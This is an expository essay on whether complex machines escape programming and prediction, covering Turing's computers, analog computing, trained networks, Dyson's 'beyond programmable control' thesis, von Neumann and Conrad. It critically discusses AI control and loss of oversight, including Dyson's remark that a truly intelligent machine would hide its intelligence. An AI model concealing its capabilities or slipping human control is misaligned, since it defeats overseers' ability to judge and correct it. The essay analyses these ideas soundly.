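# Limits on programming and predicting complex machines

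## Programs, analog machines and trained networks

For most of the computer's history, people have controlled computers by writing programs. A program is a finite set of explicit instructions that a machine follows by fixed, published rules. Computer scientists, biologists and philosophers have argued for decades over whether this method has limits, and whether machines can exist whose behaviour no program fully specifies. The historian of technology George Dyson (2019), in *The Third Law*, expects analog systems to pass beyond the control of digital programming. Engineers already train most artificial intelligence (AI) systems on examples instead of writing out rules for them. The implications for prediction and control depend on a few distinctions, which one small task can illustrate.

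A child can tell pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. In 2007 this still looked so hard for machines that Elson, Douceur and colleagues (2007), in *Asirra*, based a security test on it. Visitors to a website had to pick out the cats among twelve photographs to show that they were human. People passed 99.6% of the time. Barring a major advance in machine vision, the designers expected a computer to have at best one chance in 54,000 of passing.

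### How a computer runs a program

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) explains the digital computer by comparing it with a human clerk who calculates on paper and must follow a book of rules exactly. In the machine, a store replaces both the paper and the book. An executive unit carries out single operations, such as adding two numbers, and a control unit brings up the instructions in the right order. One of Turing's sample instructions adds the number in position 6809 of the store to the number in position 4302 and puts the result back in 4302. Inside the machine this instruction is itself a number, 6809430217, whose last two digits stand for the operation. Other instructions make the machine jump to an instruction stored in another specified position if a certain position holds 0, and otherwise continue in order. Jumps let a short program repeat a few steps as often as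 needed.

An ordinary computer is a stored-program computer, which keeps its instructions in memory in the same form as its data. A user can therefore give it a new job by changing what is in memory, without changing the hardware.

A picture, too, reaches the computer as numbers. A colour photograph 224 dots wide and 224 high, with three numbers for the colour of each dot, comes to 150,528 numbers. A simple program for sorting such pictures into cats and dogs might set a counter to zero, then check each dot in turn and add one to the counter if the dot is darker than a certain value. If the final count is above 20,000, the program prints "cat"; otherwise it prints "dog". Anyone with enough patience could follow these steps by hand and get the same answer as the machine. But the program is useless for telling cats from dogs, because it only separates dark pictures from light ones.

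Better rules are hard to write. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) give the example of the Samoyed, a white dog that looks like a wolf. Two photographs of Samoyeds in different poses and places may have little in common pixel by pixel, while photographs of a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose against the same background may be almost identical. For decades engineers dealt with this by designing "feature extractors" by hand. These procedures turn raw pixels into more useful measurements, and designing them took considerable skill and knowledge of the subject.

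The dot-counting program also shows the difference between a program and a specification. A specification states what a machine should do, whether or not it also states how. "Cats in the left pile, dogs in the right" is a specification. Abreu (2023), in *Concepts and Paradigms for Neuromorphic Programming*, distinguishes what is computed from how, since many different programs may carry out the same computation. A program may also be complete in every detail and still fail to meet the specification its author had in mind.

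### Designing, configuring, training and evolving

Writing instructions is only one way to get a machine to do a task. Abreu, who writes about "neuromorphic" hardware (computers modelled on the brain), distinguishes several activities that people loosely call programming. Engineers can *design* the task into the hardware, for instance by making a chip wired only to sort cats from dogs. Users can't program such a chip. Engineers can also build in settings and let users *configure* the machine by choosing among them, as with the connections in a reconfigurable chip. Users can then choose only from the settings provided, whereas programmers can combine small programs into larger ones without limit. Abreu concedes that there is no sharp distinction between a configurable machine and a programmable one, because much depends on how people use the machine. The biophysicist Michael Conrad defined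 programmability as the degree to which a user can make a machine do a chosen task by giving it explicit rules from a finite manual.

In *training*, the engineer supplies examples instead of writing rules, and an automatic search adjusts the machine until its answers are close to the right ones. To *evolve* a sorter, the engineer scores a population of random candidates on the pictures, keeps the best, recombines and randomly alters them, and repeats the process. Evolution can change the machine's structure as well as its settings, but it is often slow and tends to produce designs that are hard to understand. Finally, a user can *instruct* a system that already learns, as people do when they shape a Twitter feed by liking some posts and hiding others.

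Training is nearly as old as the stored-program computer. Turing estimated that about sixty people would need fifty years to write by hand a program that could pass for a person in conversation. He proposed instead building a simpler "child machine" and educating it, partly by rewards and punishments. He had tried this on a small scale, but thought his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

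Abreu counts the product of training as a program too. That usage is reasonable for an engineer, but it would settle the debate about the limits of programming by definition, because almost everything a computer does would then count as running a program. The debate is about programs in the narrower sense of instructions that one person could write out and another could follow.

### Analog and digital

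To find the middle of a road, someone could measure its width with a ruler marked in centimetres and halve the result. If the width is 743 centimetres, half is 371.5, which falls between two marks. They could instead stretch a string across the road and fold it in two, which Dyson uses as an example of a very simple analog computer. The string's length represents the road's width, and folding halves it without using numbers. The spacing of marks doesn't limit this method's precision, but the string may stretch or the hand folding it may slip.

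An analog computer, in the usual sense, computes with continuously varying physical quantities, such as voltages, that stand for the quantities in the problem. A digital computer computes with discrete symbols and restores them to exact values at each step. Maley (2022), in *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer*, compares how the two kinds of machine might represent the number 86. In the analog machine, one circuit element is at 86 volts. The digital machine stores the binary digits 01010110 in eight elements, each at five volts for a 1 or zero volts for a 0. If every voltage drifts upwards by half a volt, the digital circuit still treats 5.5 volts as a 1 and 0.5 volts as a 0, and restores them to five and zero volts. The analog machine now holds 86.5, and nothing in the circuit marks this as an error. Turing observed that, strictly speaking, discrete machines do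 not exist, because everything moves continuously, but that it is convenient to treat a switch as definitely on or off.

*Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) solves the same equation with a digital program and an analog computer. The equation is dx/dt = −λx, which describes anything that shrinks at a rate proportional to its size, and x starts at 1. The digital program advances in steps of 0.01 units of time, and at each step it adds to x its current rate of change times 0.01. If λ is 1, every step multiplies x by 0.99. After a hundred steps x is 0.3660, while the exact answer is 0.3679. Smaller steps would give a closer answer but take longer. The analog computer works continuously, using an integrator, a circuit that adds up its input over time. The user connects the integrator's output through a multiplier for λ back to its input. The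 voltage then falls just as x does, and the user reads off the answer.

Ulmann and colleagues call the wiring plan of an analog machine its program. This plan is as explicit and finite as any list of instructions, so being analog does not by itself make a machine impossible to program.

The word "analog" also has an older meaning. Analog computers got their name because they work by analogy. The user builds a model that behaves like the thing under study. *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018) distinguishes this meaning from the modern one, "working on continuous quantities". The string is analog in both senses, but some machines are analog in only one. *Analog Computing for the 21st Century* (2023) mentions digital differential analysers, which consist of interconnected computing elements like those of an analog computer but hold their values as binary digits.

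According to the survey, most of the analog machines that people built were hybrids of analog and digital parts. In one useful arrangement, the analog part quickly finds a rough answer and a digital computer refines it. Dyson finds the same mixture in a tree, which responds to its surroundings continuously and records the years in whole rings.

### Neural networks and training

A neural network is a system of simple connected units whose behaviour depends on the strengths of the connections. The numbers or physical settings that fix those strengths are called weights. Each unit multiplies every input by the weight on its connection, adds up the results and applies a rule to the sum. A common rule is to pass on a positive sum and replace a negative one with zero. With inputs of 0.5 and 0.2 and weights of 2 and −3, the sum is 0.4, which the unit passes on. If the second weight were −6, the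 sum would be −0.2 and the unit would pass on zero. The units are arranged in layers, each feeding the next. In the cat-and-dog sorter, the numbers for the dots enter at one end, and a score for "cat" and a score for "dog" come out at the other.

Before training, the scores are useless. In the training that LeCun and colleagues describe, the computer runs a few labelled pictures through the network and measures how far the scores are from the right ones. If a picture of a cat scores 0.3 for "cat" and 0.7 for "dog", the error is large. For each weight, the computer calculates how much the error would rise or fall if that weight were slightly larger, then changes the weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this with batch after batch of pictures until the average error stops falling. The engineers then try the network on a test set of pictures not used in training,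 because a network that had only memorised its examples would be of little use.

*Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) describes an ordinary image network trained on 20,000 photographs of cats and dogs. Part of the network had already been trained on another collection of images. It correctly classified 98% of 5,000 other photographs, though nobody had programmed it with rules about ears or whiskers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that the early layers of an image network may come to detect edges and simple shapes, which later layers combine into patterns such as faces, and that all of this results from adjusting the network's weights.

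Trained classifiers defeated the Asirra test, which asked users to tell cats from dogs in twelve pictures. In *Machine Learning Attacks Against the Asirra CAPTCHA*, Golle trained a classifier on colour and texture measurements. It got 82.7% of single pictures right, enough to pass the test about one time in ten. By early 2014, a neural network had won a public cats-and-dogs contest with 98.9% correct, as KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Wins Dogs vs Cats competition on Kaggle* (2014) reported. At that rate, it would pass a twelve-picture test almost nine times in ten if its mistakes were independent.

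Training still needs a kind of specification, which Abreu and Pedersen (2024), in *Neuromorphic Programming*, locate in the set of examples and the formula for measuring error. This specification is incomplete because it defines the right answer for 20,000 photographs but not what the network should do with a fox, a cartoon cat or a dog in a cat costume. The network will still produce two scores for each of these.

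### Specified, predicted, understood, controlled

People who worry that a machine has escaped its programmers may be asking any of four questions: whether anyone can fully specify what it does, whether anyone can predict it, whether anyone understands how it works, and whether anyone can control it. A "yes" to one does not guarantee a "yes" to another.

A computer program that runs a fair game of roulette sets out every step, including the rule that turns one hidden number into the next and then into a pocket on the wheel. The program is deterministic, meaning that its present state and input entirely fix its next state. Players still cannot forecast the next spin, although they know that on a wheel with 37 pockets each number should come up about once in 37 spins. Turing had a similar program on the computer at Manchester, small enough to fit in 1,000 units of storage. Given one sixteen-figure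 number, it returned another, and he defied anyone to work out from these outputs what it would return for an untried number. A person with a copy of the program could find the answer by running it, but a machine is predictable in the useful sense only if someone can forecast its behavior, to a stated accuracy, sooner or with less computation than by running the machine itself. Predictability also depends on what one wants to forecast. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) points out that people sometimes write software precisely to get results they could not have predicted, and that conventional software still rarely does anything outside its intended scope.

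Prediction does not require understanding either. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes six hypothetical self-driving systems with the same average score, 62.5%. One does worse as the road gets more winding, another as the fog thickens, and in others the failures follow no simple pattern. A passenger who knows the first system's record can judge whether to take it over a mountain pass without knowing how it works. Similarly, the owner of the cat-and-dog network can expect about two mistakes in every hundred pictures of the familiar kind without being able to explain any of them.

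People can understand a machine without being able to control it. The maker of a firework rocket knows its chemistry and can predict roughly how high it will fly, but nobody can stop it once the fuse has burnt down.

A sheepdog is the opposite case. The shepherd can send it left or right, stop it with a whistle and call it off. This is close to what *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* means by control: a person can at any moment halt the system, overrule its decisions or correct its behaviour, and so keep it within its operating limits. Yet no one has written down what the dog should do at each step, and no one could list in advance every case it might meet, such as a ewe that turns round and stamps at it. The shepherd does rely on one prediction, that the dog will stop at the whistle, and can leave most of the rest to the dog.

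## George Dyson's argument that machines are passing beyond programming

George Dyson expects people to lose the kind of hold on their machines that a shepherd has on a dog. Dyson (2019), in *AI That Evolves in the Wild*, introduces himself to a room of scientists as a high-school dropout who has never done science and who tells stories about the past. He made his case in two essays of 2019, "Childhood's End" and "The Third Law", and in a book, *Analogia: The Emergence of Technology Beyond Programmable Control* (2020). The three overlap a good deal, and in neither essay does he set the argument out in steps. Put in order, it runs roughly like this:

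1. Programmers control machines only through code.
2. Nature uses digital code for heredity, but analog networks for intelligence and control.
3. Large networks of digital computers now work collectively as analog systems.
4. Such systems have no code by which anyone could hold them.
5. So the next machines will be beyond programmable control.

In *Childhood's End*, Dyson (2019) says that programmers once controlled the machines because they wrote all the instructions. Then computers multiplied faster than people could write for them, he says, and machines began supplying instructions to other machines. His earlier book, *Turing's Cathedral* (2012), complicates this history by recounting Turing's proof that no general method can work out every program's behaviour from its text. Even early programmers, then, could specify every step without necessarily knowing what the program would do.

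In biology, heredity is encoded in genes, which are strings of discrete chemical letters, while control of an animal's moment-to-moment behaviour depends on its nervous system. *Analog...The Revolution That Dares Not Speak Its Name* (Dyson, 2015) explains this division by arguing that one small change in a code can alter an instruction. This helps evolution, which tries out changes from one generation to the next, but hinders a body that has to control itself from one millisecond to the next.

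The claim about large networks rests on an analogy with vacuum tubes. After the Second World War, engineers built digital computers from these analog components. Dyson thinks that digital components are now forming analog systems, without anyone having planned it. Nobody using a vacuum tube tracks single electrons, because only the flow matters, and he believes the same is true of bits in large networks. One click on a video makes almost no difference, but the rate of clicks may determine how many people the site shows it to. A network's complexity lies in its pattern of connections, and Dyson says that nobody can change the outcome by changing one bit, as they can in a program.

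In *Analogia*, Dyson places this argument in a history of four epochs. People first had only tools they could make by hand, then machines that could make other machines, then digital codes that could copy themselves. In the fourth epoch, the present, people are still involved but no longer in control. They blame "the algorithm", but Dyson writes that there is no longer "any identifiable algorithm at the helm". The Marginalian's *Trees, Whales, and Our Digital Future* (2021) reproduces the passage.

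"Beyond programmable control" could mean that nobody will be able to control these machines by programming them, or that nobody will be able to control them at all. The first follows almost at once if the machines have no code. But Dyson also predicts, at the end of "The Third Law", that people who try to build machines to control everything will end up building one that controls them. That conclusion requires programming to be the only way to control a machine. If there are other ways, a machine without code may still be under control.

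### Air defence, traffic and friendships

Dyson's oldest example is SAGE, the American air-defence system of the late 1950s. Its operators needed a continuously updated map of all commercial air traffic to pick out hostile aircraft. SAGE led to Sabre, the first integrated system for booking airline seats in real time. According to Dyson, Sabre and its successors began as a map of available seats and came to control where and when airliners flew.

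An airline booking system is largely digital, since it counts seats in whole numbers and records each one as sold or unsold. Airlines also remain in control, because they still set fares and choose routes. The system lets thousands of separate bookings influence those choices quickly. No single planner draws up the resulting pattern of flights, but no single planner decides where all the bakeries in a city go either.

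The live traffic map is a better example of Dyson's argument. Drivers get the map in exchange for reporting their speed and position. If it shows 25 minutes by the main road and 18 by a back road, drivers switch to the back road, which fills up, and their slower speeds go back into the map. Eventually both routes take about 22 minutes. Nobody chose how many cars would use each road, and Dyson concludes that the only controlling model of the system is the system itself.

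The computers behind the map are digital. The map is analog only in the older sense of being a working model that changes with the traffic. Its operator can change the rule by which the app ranks routes. If the operator's engineers add a ten-minute penalty to any route past a school, many drivers will be back on the main road the same afternoon. The engineers can control the traffic very effectively this way, even though they may not be able to say exactly where the new queues will form. The town can also close the back road.

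Dyson's third case is the social graph, the web of who knows whom. He writes that a small college could keep this in a central database, but a larger one would be overwhelming to maintain. He considers it better to hand out free copies of a simple program, hosted locally, and let the network update itself. In his account, the model of the social graph then becomes the social graph and spreads from the campus to the world.

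Facebook resembles this description, except that it is not hosted locally. Gershenfeld (2019), in *Morphogenesis for the Design of Design*, mentions a former student who built and runs the company's computers, and describes such work as turning billions of dollars and hundreds of megawatts into information. Users everywhere supply the content, including friendships that no programmer could have listed in advance. But Facebook is only partly decentralised, because the company still decides which posts people see first and which friends to suggest, and it can delete accounts.

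Dyson seems to be of two minds about these firms. In "Childhood's End" he writes that no one is at the controls, but also that new gatekeepers rule a growing part of the world by controlling the flow of information. The philosopher Evan Selinger would emphasize the gatekeepers. In *Why Technologists Fail to Think of Moderation as a Virtue*, Selinger (2019) reviews *Possible Minds*, the essay collection in which "The Third Law" appeared, and regrets that its editor included so little political economy. Companies shape many decisions about how AI enters people's lives, and talk of systems that run themselves can distract from that. Dyson could fairly answer that a company doesn't choose the consequences of a ranking rule just by choosing the rule, but this is a point about how hard consequences are to predict, and it applies to tax laws as well.

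Publishers Weekly complained that *Analogia* offers little support for its predictions beyond a brief sketch of how complex networks, such as the air-defence system, can develop a logic of their own. Chivers (2020), in *Where will our inventions lead?*, kept expecting Dyson to explain how the chapters on Leibniz, the Apache wars and kayaks fitted together, and decided halfway through that he was reading a memoir. He enjoyed it as one, but found the conclusion about machines becoming our masters "overly pat". Kirkus Reviews was much warmer and gave the book a starred review, though mainly for its range and the thoughts it provokes.

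### The three laws

In "The Third Law", Dyson supports his forecast with three "laws of artificial intelligence". He names the first after the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby: any effective control system must be as complex as the system it controls. (Ashby's own law is narrower and concerns the range of responses a regulator needs.) The second, which Dyson credits to the mathematician John von Neumann, is that the simplest description of a complex system's behaviour is the system itself. The third is that no system simple enough to understand is complicated enough to behave intelligently.

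Von Neumann was far more tentative. His remark comes from his 1948 talk *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, which discusses a theorem by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts about networks of idealised nerve cells, each of which either fires or does not. They proved that such a network can produce any behaviour that someone can describe completely and unambiguously in a finite number of words. Von Neumann then asked whether people can describe every behaviour in that way.

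Von Neumann's example was recognising a triangle. A triangle is easy to define as three straight lines arranged in a certain way, but people also recognise triangles that have curved sides, have gaps in their sides or consist only of shading, and every such case makes the description longer. Triangles are a tiny part of what people can recognise by sight. Von Neumann thought it "perfectly possible" that the only practical way to define visual resemblance was to describe the connections of the visual brain. He said that, in this area, a real object might be the simplest description of itself.

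Von Neumann returned to the idea in lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, which Arthur Burks later edited for *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*. He roughly estimated that the visual part of the brain was a network of about two billion relays, and said it was not clear in advance that anything shorter than the network itself would describe what it did. He cited a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel in support, but admitted that he was twisting it a little. Burks could not work out which theorem von Neumann meant, so he wrote to Gödel.

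Gödel guessed that von Neumann had in mind the result that nobody can define truth for a language's sentences within that same language. This result shows that describing what a mechanism does can require more abstract terms than describing the mechanism. But Gödel added that it "implies nothing as to the number of symbols necessary", and that the description of the behaviour might well be shorter. He suggested a better argument, based on universal computing machines. No procedure can predict everything that such a machine will do, so a complete description of its behaviour would have to list infinitely many cases. If ordinary finite mechanisms resemble this extreme case, their behaviour might also take longer to describe than their wiring, which Gödel called von Neumann's conjecture.

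Dyson has therefore turned a conjecture, made with one part of the brain in mind, into the defining feature of all complex systems. Even if the conjecture were true, it would not support his argument. McCulloch and Pitts's cells are all-or-none devices, so an object that is its own simplest description could be digital. A controller also doesn't usually need a complete description, as the shepherd's whistle shows. Von Neumann himself took the difficulty of describing such objects as a reason to look for a new logical theory of complicated machines.

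One of von Neumann's remarks does help Dyson, however. He suspected that with very complicated things, people may reach a point "where doing a thing is quicker than describing it". This is close to what Dyson calls the loophole in his third law, that people can build something without understanding it. Dyson is right that the third law therefore offers no reassurance about superhuman intelligence, since people might build it without understanding intelligence. For example, the engineers who trained a network to tell cats from dogs did not first have to work out how anyone recognises a cat.

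The law itself is harder to assess, because Dyson gives no measure of "understandable" or "intelligent" and no argument that a system can't be both. Understanding comes in degrees, and researchers have explained parts of some trained networks without explaining the whole. Dyson concludes from the loophole that "provably 'good' AI is a myth" and that our relationship with true AI will always be a matter of faith. But trust can rest on evidence that falls short of proof. Airline passengers, for example, have no proof that a pilot is competent, and rely on examinations, flying hours and accident records.

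Dyson also told the scientists that the test of an intelligent machine is whether it is intelligent enough not to reveal its intelligence. This test is hard to apply because a machine that hid its intelligence perfectly would look exactly like one that had none, so no observation could count against the idea.

### Whether the argument needs analog machines

The computer designer Daniel Hillis asked Dyson whether he was making too much of the distinction between continuous and discrete. "Oh, I'm definitely making too much of it," Dyson replied. Hillis saw analog and digital as two ways of coping with noise. An analog device typically filters out some frequencies, while a digital device rules out some signal levels, such as anything between zero and five volts. He called this an engineering trick, with advantages and disadvantages but no deep consequences for intelligence. He also complained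 that people mix up at least three questions: whether a machine's signals are continuous, whether its structure resembles the thing it computes about, and whether its instructions are stored separately or built into its structure.

The nervous system's code can be described as analog or digital. A nerve that signals pressure sends identical pulses, and sends them faster as the pressure rises. In von Neumann's example, it sends 125 a second under high pressure and 71 under a lower one. Dyson cites von Neumann on this pulse-frequency code and classifies it as analog because the meaning lies in the rate. Von Neumann called the nerve a digital organ because each pulse is either there or not, and said that it expresses numbers by counting pulses, where a computer would use binary digits. Expressing a number around a million this way takes a million pulses instead of about 20 binary digits, but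 a single error does less damage. Losing one pulse changes the number by one, while an error in the leading binary digit changes it by more than 500,000.

The two men agree about the nerve but disagree about what to call it. Dyson values the nerve's tolerance for small errors, which he contrasts with the fragility of code. Engineers can build that tolerance into a digital system if they use extra signals.

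The physicist Neil Gershenfeld, another contributor to *Possible Minds*, thinks that Dyson's side of the comparison leaves out the main advantage of digital machines, which is that digital symbols allow people to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. In *Digital Reality*, Gershenfeld (2015) recalls the differential analyser at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a roomful of gears and pulleys whose answers got worse with time. Suppose instead that a wire carries digital symbols and gets each 0 or 1 wrong one time in ten. If the sender transmits every digit three times and the receiver takes a majority vote, the error rate falls to 2.8%, and with five copies it is below 0.9%. The error rate continues to fall exponentially as the sender adds copies. This works only while the noise is below a threshold. If the wire were wrong more than half the time, voting would increase the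 error rate.

Gershenfeld finds the same principle in living cells. An ordinary chemical reaction goes wrong about once in a hundred times. The ribosome, which assembles proteins from discrete parts, makes about one error in 10,000. DNA copying has a further correction step and makes about one error in 100 million. He argues that without this, nothing as complicated as an animal could exist.

Dyson can accept all of Gershenfeld's argument, since he already assigns error correction to the genes and control to the nerves. Gershenfeld does not want to choose between analog and digital either, and a company that came out of his laboratory makes chips that pass through continuous values before producing a digital answer. His argument is a stronger objection to the idea that giant networks have outgrown their code. A social network can reach its present size because every computer in it restores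 its bits to exact values. For the same reason, engineers can inspect each of those computers, copy its contents and change its instructions precisely.

Dyson's best reply is to drop the word "analog". When Hillis pressed him, he said he also meant that nature builds very intelligent systems without any programming. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had just suggested that organisation mattered more than whether a machine was analog or digital. On this reading, the machines that matter are those whose behaviour depends on a pattern of connections that no one wrote. Dyson had allowed for this reading in 2015, when he accepted that the analog devices he had in mind might run as higher-level processes on digital parts.

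But digital neural networks already fit that description, since engineers train them and no programmer chooses the individual weights. In "The Third Law" Dyson mentions such networks only briefly, as simulations of the real thing, and focuses on brain-like chips and the big internet companies. Other essays in Brockman's *Possible Minds* (2019) raise similar worries about digital learning machines, including those by the computer scientists Judea Pearl and Stuart Russell. Pearl complains that when such a system fails, people don't know what went wrong or what to fix. Russell fears superintelligent machines with badly specified objectives, whose actions people could not predict.

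This preserves much of Dyson's forecast but not his claim that there is nothing to take hold of. A trained network in a digital computer has billions of weights, and its owner can read, copy or alter any of them, but it is hard to know which ones to alter. Dyson seems to have come to share the concern about digital systems. Skeptic lists him among the signatories of a March 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to pause the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. That request makes sense only if someone is able to stop the training.

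### Steering without a program

People controlled things long before they had code. One example in *Analogia* is the first nuclear reactor designed to shut down automatically, which Dyson's father, the physicist Freeman Dyson, worked on. Its designers built the limit into the material, so the chain reaction slows as the fuel heats up, without any need for a program.

Large social systems also have loose controls. Dyson says that economies have long been hybrid analog and digital networks, and that what has changed is how fast information moves through them. Governments influence economies all the time through taxes and interest rates, without code that sets prices. In a passage from *Possible Minds* that Selinger quotes, the psychologist Steven Pinker describes laws, norms and institutions as channels of feedback through which a society wards off disorder and pursues its goals. Selinger considers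 Pinker much too hopeful about how well they work. But even weak controls offer a way to control a machine without code, and they can be strengthened.

Dyson's strongest answer is that feedback runs in both directions. In "Childhood's End", he writes that most people, most of the time, now follow instructions that computers give them. The drivers who could object to a traffic map also obey it. The map's operator may be able to rewrite its ranking rule in an afternoon but still find it very hard to switch the map off, because delivery firms and ambulance crews now plan their routes by it. That is a real loss of control, but it comes from dependence, and people could become just as dependent on a conventional program in which a programmer had written every line.

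## What a machine gives up to be programmable

George Dyson expects machines to pass beyond programming but says little about what they would gain by it. The biophysicist Michael Conrad offered an answer, arguing from 1972 onwards that programmability limits what a machine can do, because builders who want it to follow written rules must suppress most of what its materials could otherwise do.

In a 1988 chapter, "The Price of Programmability", Conrad called a real machine programmable if its user's manual is finite, according to notes by Langdon, who keeps a bibliography of research on evolving programs. *Conformation-Based Computing* (Conrad and Zauner, 2003) explains what this requires. The user must be able to set the machine's starting state and choose the formal rules that take it from one state to the next, and the machine must interpret those rules exactly as the manual says. Turing's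 computer passes this test because a few pages can list all its operations, and "add" means the same thing however long the program is.

Proteins fail the test for programmability. A protein is a chain of amino acids, typically a few hundred. The cell's DNA fixes their order, and the chain then folds by itself into a shape that determines what the protein does. In *The importance of molecular hierarchy in information processing* (1972), Conrad pointed out that no sequence of instructions guides this folding. Each amino acid's effect depends on many of the others, so a manual could not list the effects one by one. He concluded that DNA is not a program for the cell's behaviour.

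Conrad separated analog computers from proteins because users still determine what an analog computer solves by choosing and connecting its parts. His dividing line therefore differs from Dyson's, which separates analog from digital.

Under the tradeoff principle, a highly programmable machine must give up some efficiency and evolutionary adaptability. Conrad and Zauner put it more strongly, calling the three properties "incompatible". Efficiency here means how much problem-solving a machine can do with a given number of particles. Evolutionary adaptability is how easily a system can improve through small random changes and selection.

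A computation that Leonard Adleman carried out with DNA in 1994 illustrates what a machine gives up to be programmable. The task was to find a route that visits every point in a network exactly once, like a tour of towns joined by one-way roads. Adleman gave each town a short DNA sequence, and each road a strand that could join the sequences of the towns at its ends. In the test tube, matching strands stuck together into longer chains, each of which represented a route. Adleman then picked out the chains that contained every town. Each set of strands encodes only one map. In *Parallel Computing with DNA*, Zauner and Conrad call such a device an instance machine, the opposite extreme from a general-purpose computer.

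The scheme works because chemists can predict on paper which strands will stick together. But DNA also twists and bends in ways that depend on the whole strand, and the designer has to prevent or ignore these effects. *DNA as a vehicle for the self-assembly model of computing* (Conrad and Zauner, 1998) treats them as an enormous wasted resource and proposes a device that would sort patterns of signals by how much of the DNA twisted left rather than right. Nobody could program its sorting rule directly, so users would have to breed the device for the task by trial and selection.

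### Counting the tables

Conrad and Zauner support the principle with a counting argument. They describe what a machine does as a table with one row for every possible input and the correct output written in each row. If the inputs are n bits long, the table has 2^n rows. If the outputs are m bits long, filling in the whole table takes m × 2^n bits, so there are 2^(m × 2^n) different tables. There are only 2^b programs of b bits. Even if no two of them did the same thing, they could produce at most this fraction of the tables:

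2^b / 2^(m × 2^n) = 2^(b − m × 2^n)

Suppose a machine has four-bit inputs, a one-bit output and eight-bit programs. A table listing the output for each input has 16 rows, and there are 2^16, or 65,536, ways to fill it in. There are only 256 programs, so they can produce at most one in 256 of the possible tables.

The fraction shrinks very quickly as the inputs grow. Conrad and Zauner take a black-and-white picture of 10 by 10 dots, about the size of one character on a computer screen, and ask whether it contains a certain feature. The input is 100 bits long, so the table has about 1.27 × 10^30 rows. Writing out an arbitrary table of this size would take more than 10^20 gigabytes. Some tables have very short programs. If the question is whether the picture is entirely black, every row but one holds the same answer, and a single line of code can replace the table. But most tables have no description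 much shorter than themselves. Conrad and Zauner therefore regard the general-purpose computer as a specialised device for the few tables that people can compress into a program. They cite von Neumann's remark about the visual brain as a forerunner of this idea.

The arithmetic is right, but it counts every table equally, including those nobody would want. The answers in a typical table are random, as if each row had been filled in by a coin toss, so two pictures that differ by one dot are as likely to get opposite answers as the same one. Real tasks are rarely like this, since a photograph of a cat still shows a cat after one dot changes.

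In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) used trained networks to compress the labels in standard image datasets, counting the size of the network as part of the compressed file. The compressed files were far smaller than random labels would have allowed. They then arranged other kinds of data, such as airline delay records, as images and gave them to networks designed for images. These networks also found regularities, although the data had no spatial structure.

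Zauner (2005), in *Molecular Information Technology*, concedes that whether the tables beyond the reach of programs are useful "is an open question". He thinks some probably are, because organisms cope so well with ambiguous patterns. But a task can be too hard for people to write down and still be highly compressible. For example, a colour photograph 224 pixels square consists of 150,528 numbers. If each number takes eight bits, the table for sorting such photographs into cats and dogs has 2^1,204,224 rows. A network for this task with 25 million 16-bit weights takes 400 million bits to describe, which is far more than anyone would write by hand but a tiny fraction of the size of the table.

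The same count limits trained machines. Those 400 million bits allow at most 2^400,000,000 different networks, so however the engineers choose among them, they can get only a tiny fraction of the possible tables. Goldblum and colleagues prove a related limit for learning. If someone labels a large set of pictures by tossing coins, a network of fixed size can do little better than guess. A network that takes a million bits to describe could get only about 52% right on a billion such pictures.

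Conrad and Zauner come close to conceding this point. They say that a user must select the desired table from all the possible ones, explicitly by programming or implicitly by training. In their 1998 paper they noted that the problem of adapting a machine to arbitrary groupings of its n-bit inputs grows as 2^(2^n), which gives 65,536 groupings for four-bit inputs, about four billion for five-bit inputs and about 18 billion billion for six-bit inputs. They called the problem intractable for any known model of computation. In 2003 they allowed that adaptive molecular systems may not be able to carry out more functions than programmable ones, but maintained that the adaptive systems' functions can be more complex.

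A programmable machine starts out simple, so its programmer has to supply the complexity. A protein is already complex, but its complexity may be of the wrong kind for the task. The veins in a slab of marble would take a very long description to capture, but they are little help to someone who wants a portrait. Evolution and training have to find materials whose natural behaviour suits the task or can be adjusted until it does.

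Conrad was right that the people who write programs are a bottleneck, and Turing wanted to educate a machine instead for the same reason. But training removes this bottleneck on an ordinary digital computer too.

### Interactions that go unused

The argument about efficiency also rests on a count. A machine with n parts has about n^2 possible interactions if each part can affect every other. In a programmable machine, a part must still behave as described in the manual when the builder adds more parts. Conrad and Zauner infer that each part can have only a fixed number of inputs, C, so the machine uses only C × n interactions, or a fraction C/n of those possible.

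With 1,000 parts and ten inputs each, the machine uses 10,000 of a million possible interactions, or 1%. With a million parts, it uses 0.001%. The fraction is lower still if the machine works serially, with only a few parts active at any moment. If ten of the 1,000 parts are active at a time, Conrad and Zauner's formula gives 10/1,000^2, or 0.001%. They think their count overstates the fraction because it treats single particles as parts, while real components need many particles to behave as predictably as a manual requires.

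The weakness of this argument is the n^2, because in many materials parts affect only their neighbours. *Beyond Silicon* (2026), a review of physical neural networks, gives chemical reactions, mechanical stress and conduction between adjacent elements as examples. If each of 1,000 parts in such a material affects ten neighbours, there are 10,000 interactions, the same number as in the programmable machine. Some interactions also don't help solve a problem, such as the constant collisions between molecules in a cup of tea.

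*Beyond Silicon* does support a more modest form of the argument. Physical devices are most efficient when the material naturally performs the calculation someone needs, such as diffusion or the spreading of waves. Zauner's example is a lens, which can carry out a Fourier transform, a way of breaking an image down into simple wave patterns, as light passes through it. He adds that such shortcuts limit what the device can be used for. *Beyond Silicon* also points out that a fair measure of efficiency has to count the digital equipment that feeds signals into the device and reads them out.

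Digital neural networks get around the limit in another way. A layer of 1,000 units that feeds every unit in another layer of 1,000 has a million connections. The logic gates that run the network have only a few inputs each, but they can perform a million multiplications a few at a time. The fixed number of inputs per gate therefore makes the computation take more time and energy but doesn't prevent the interactions.

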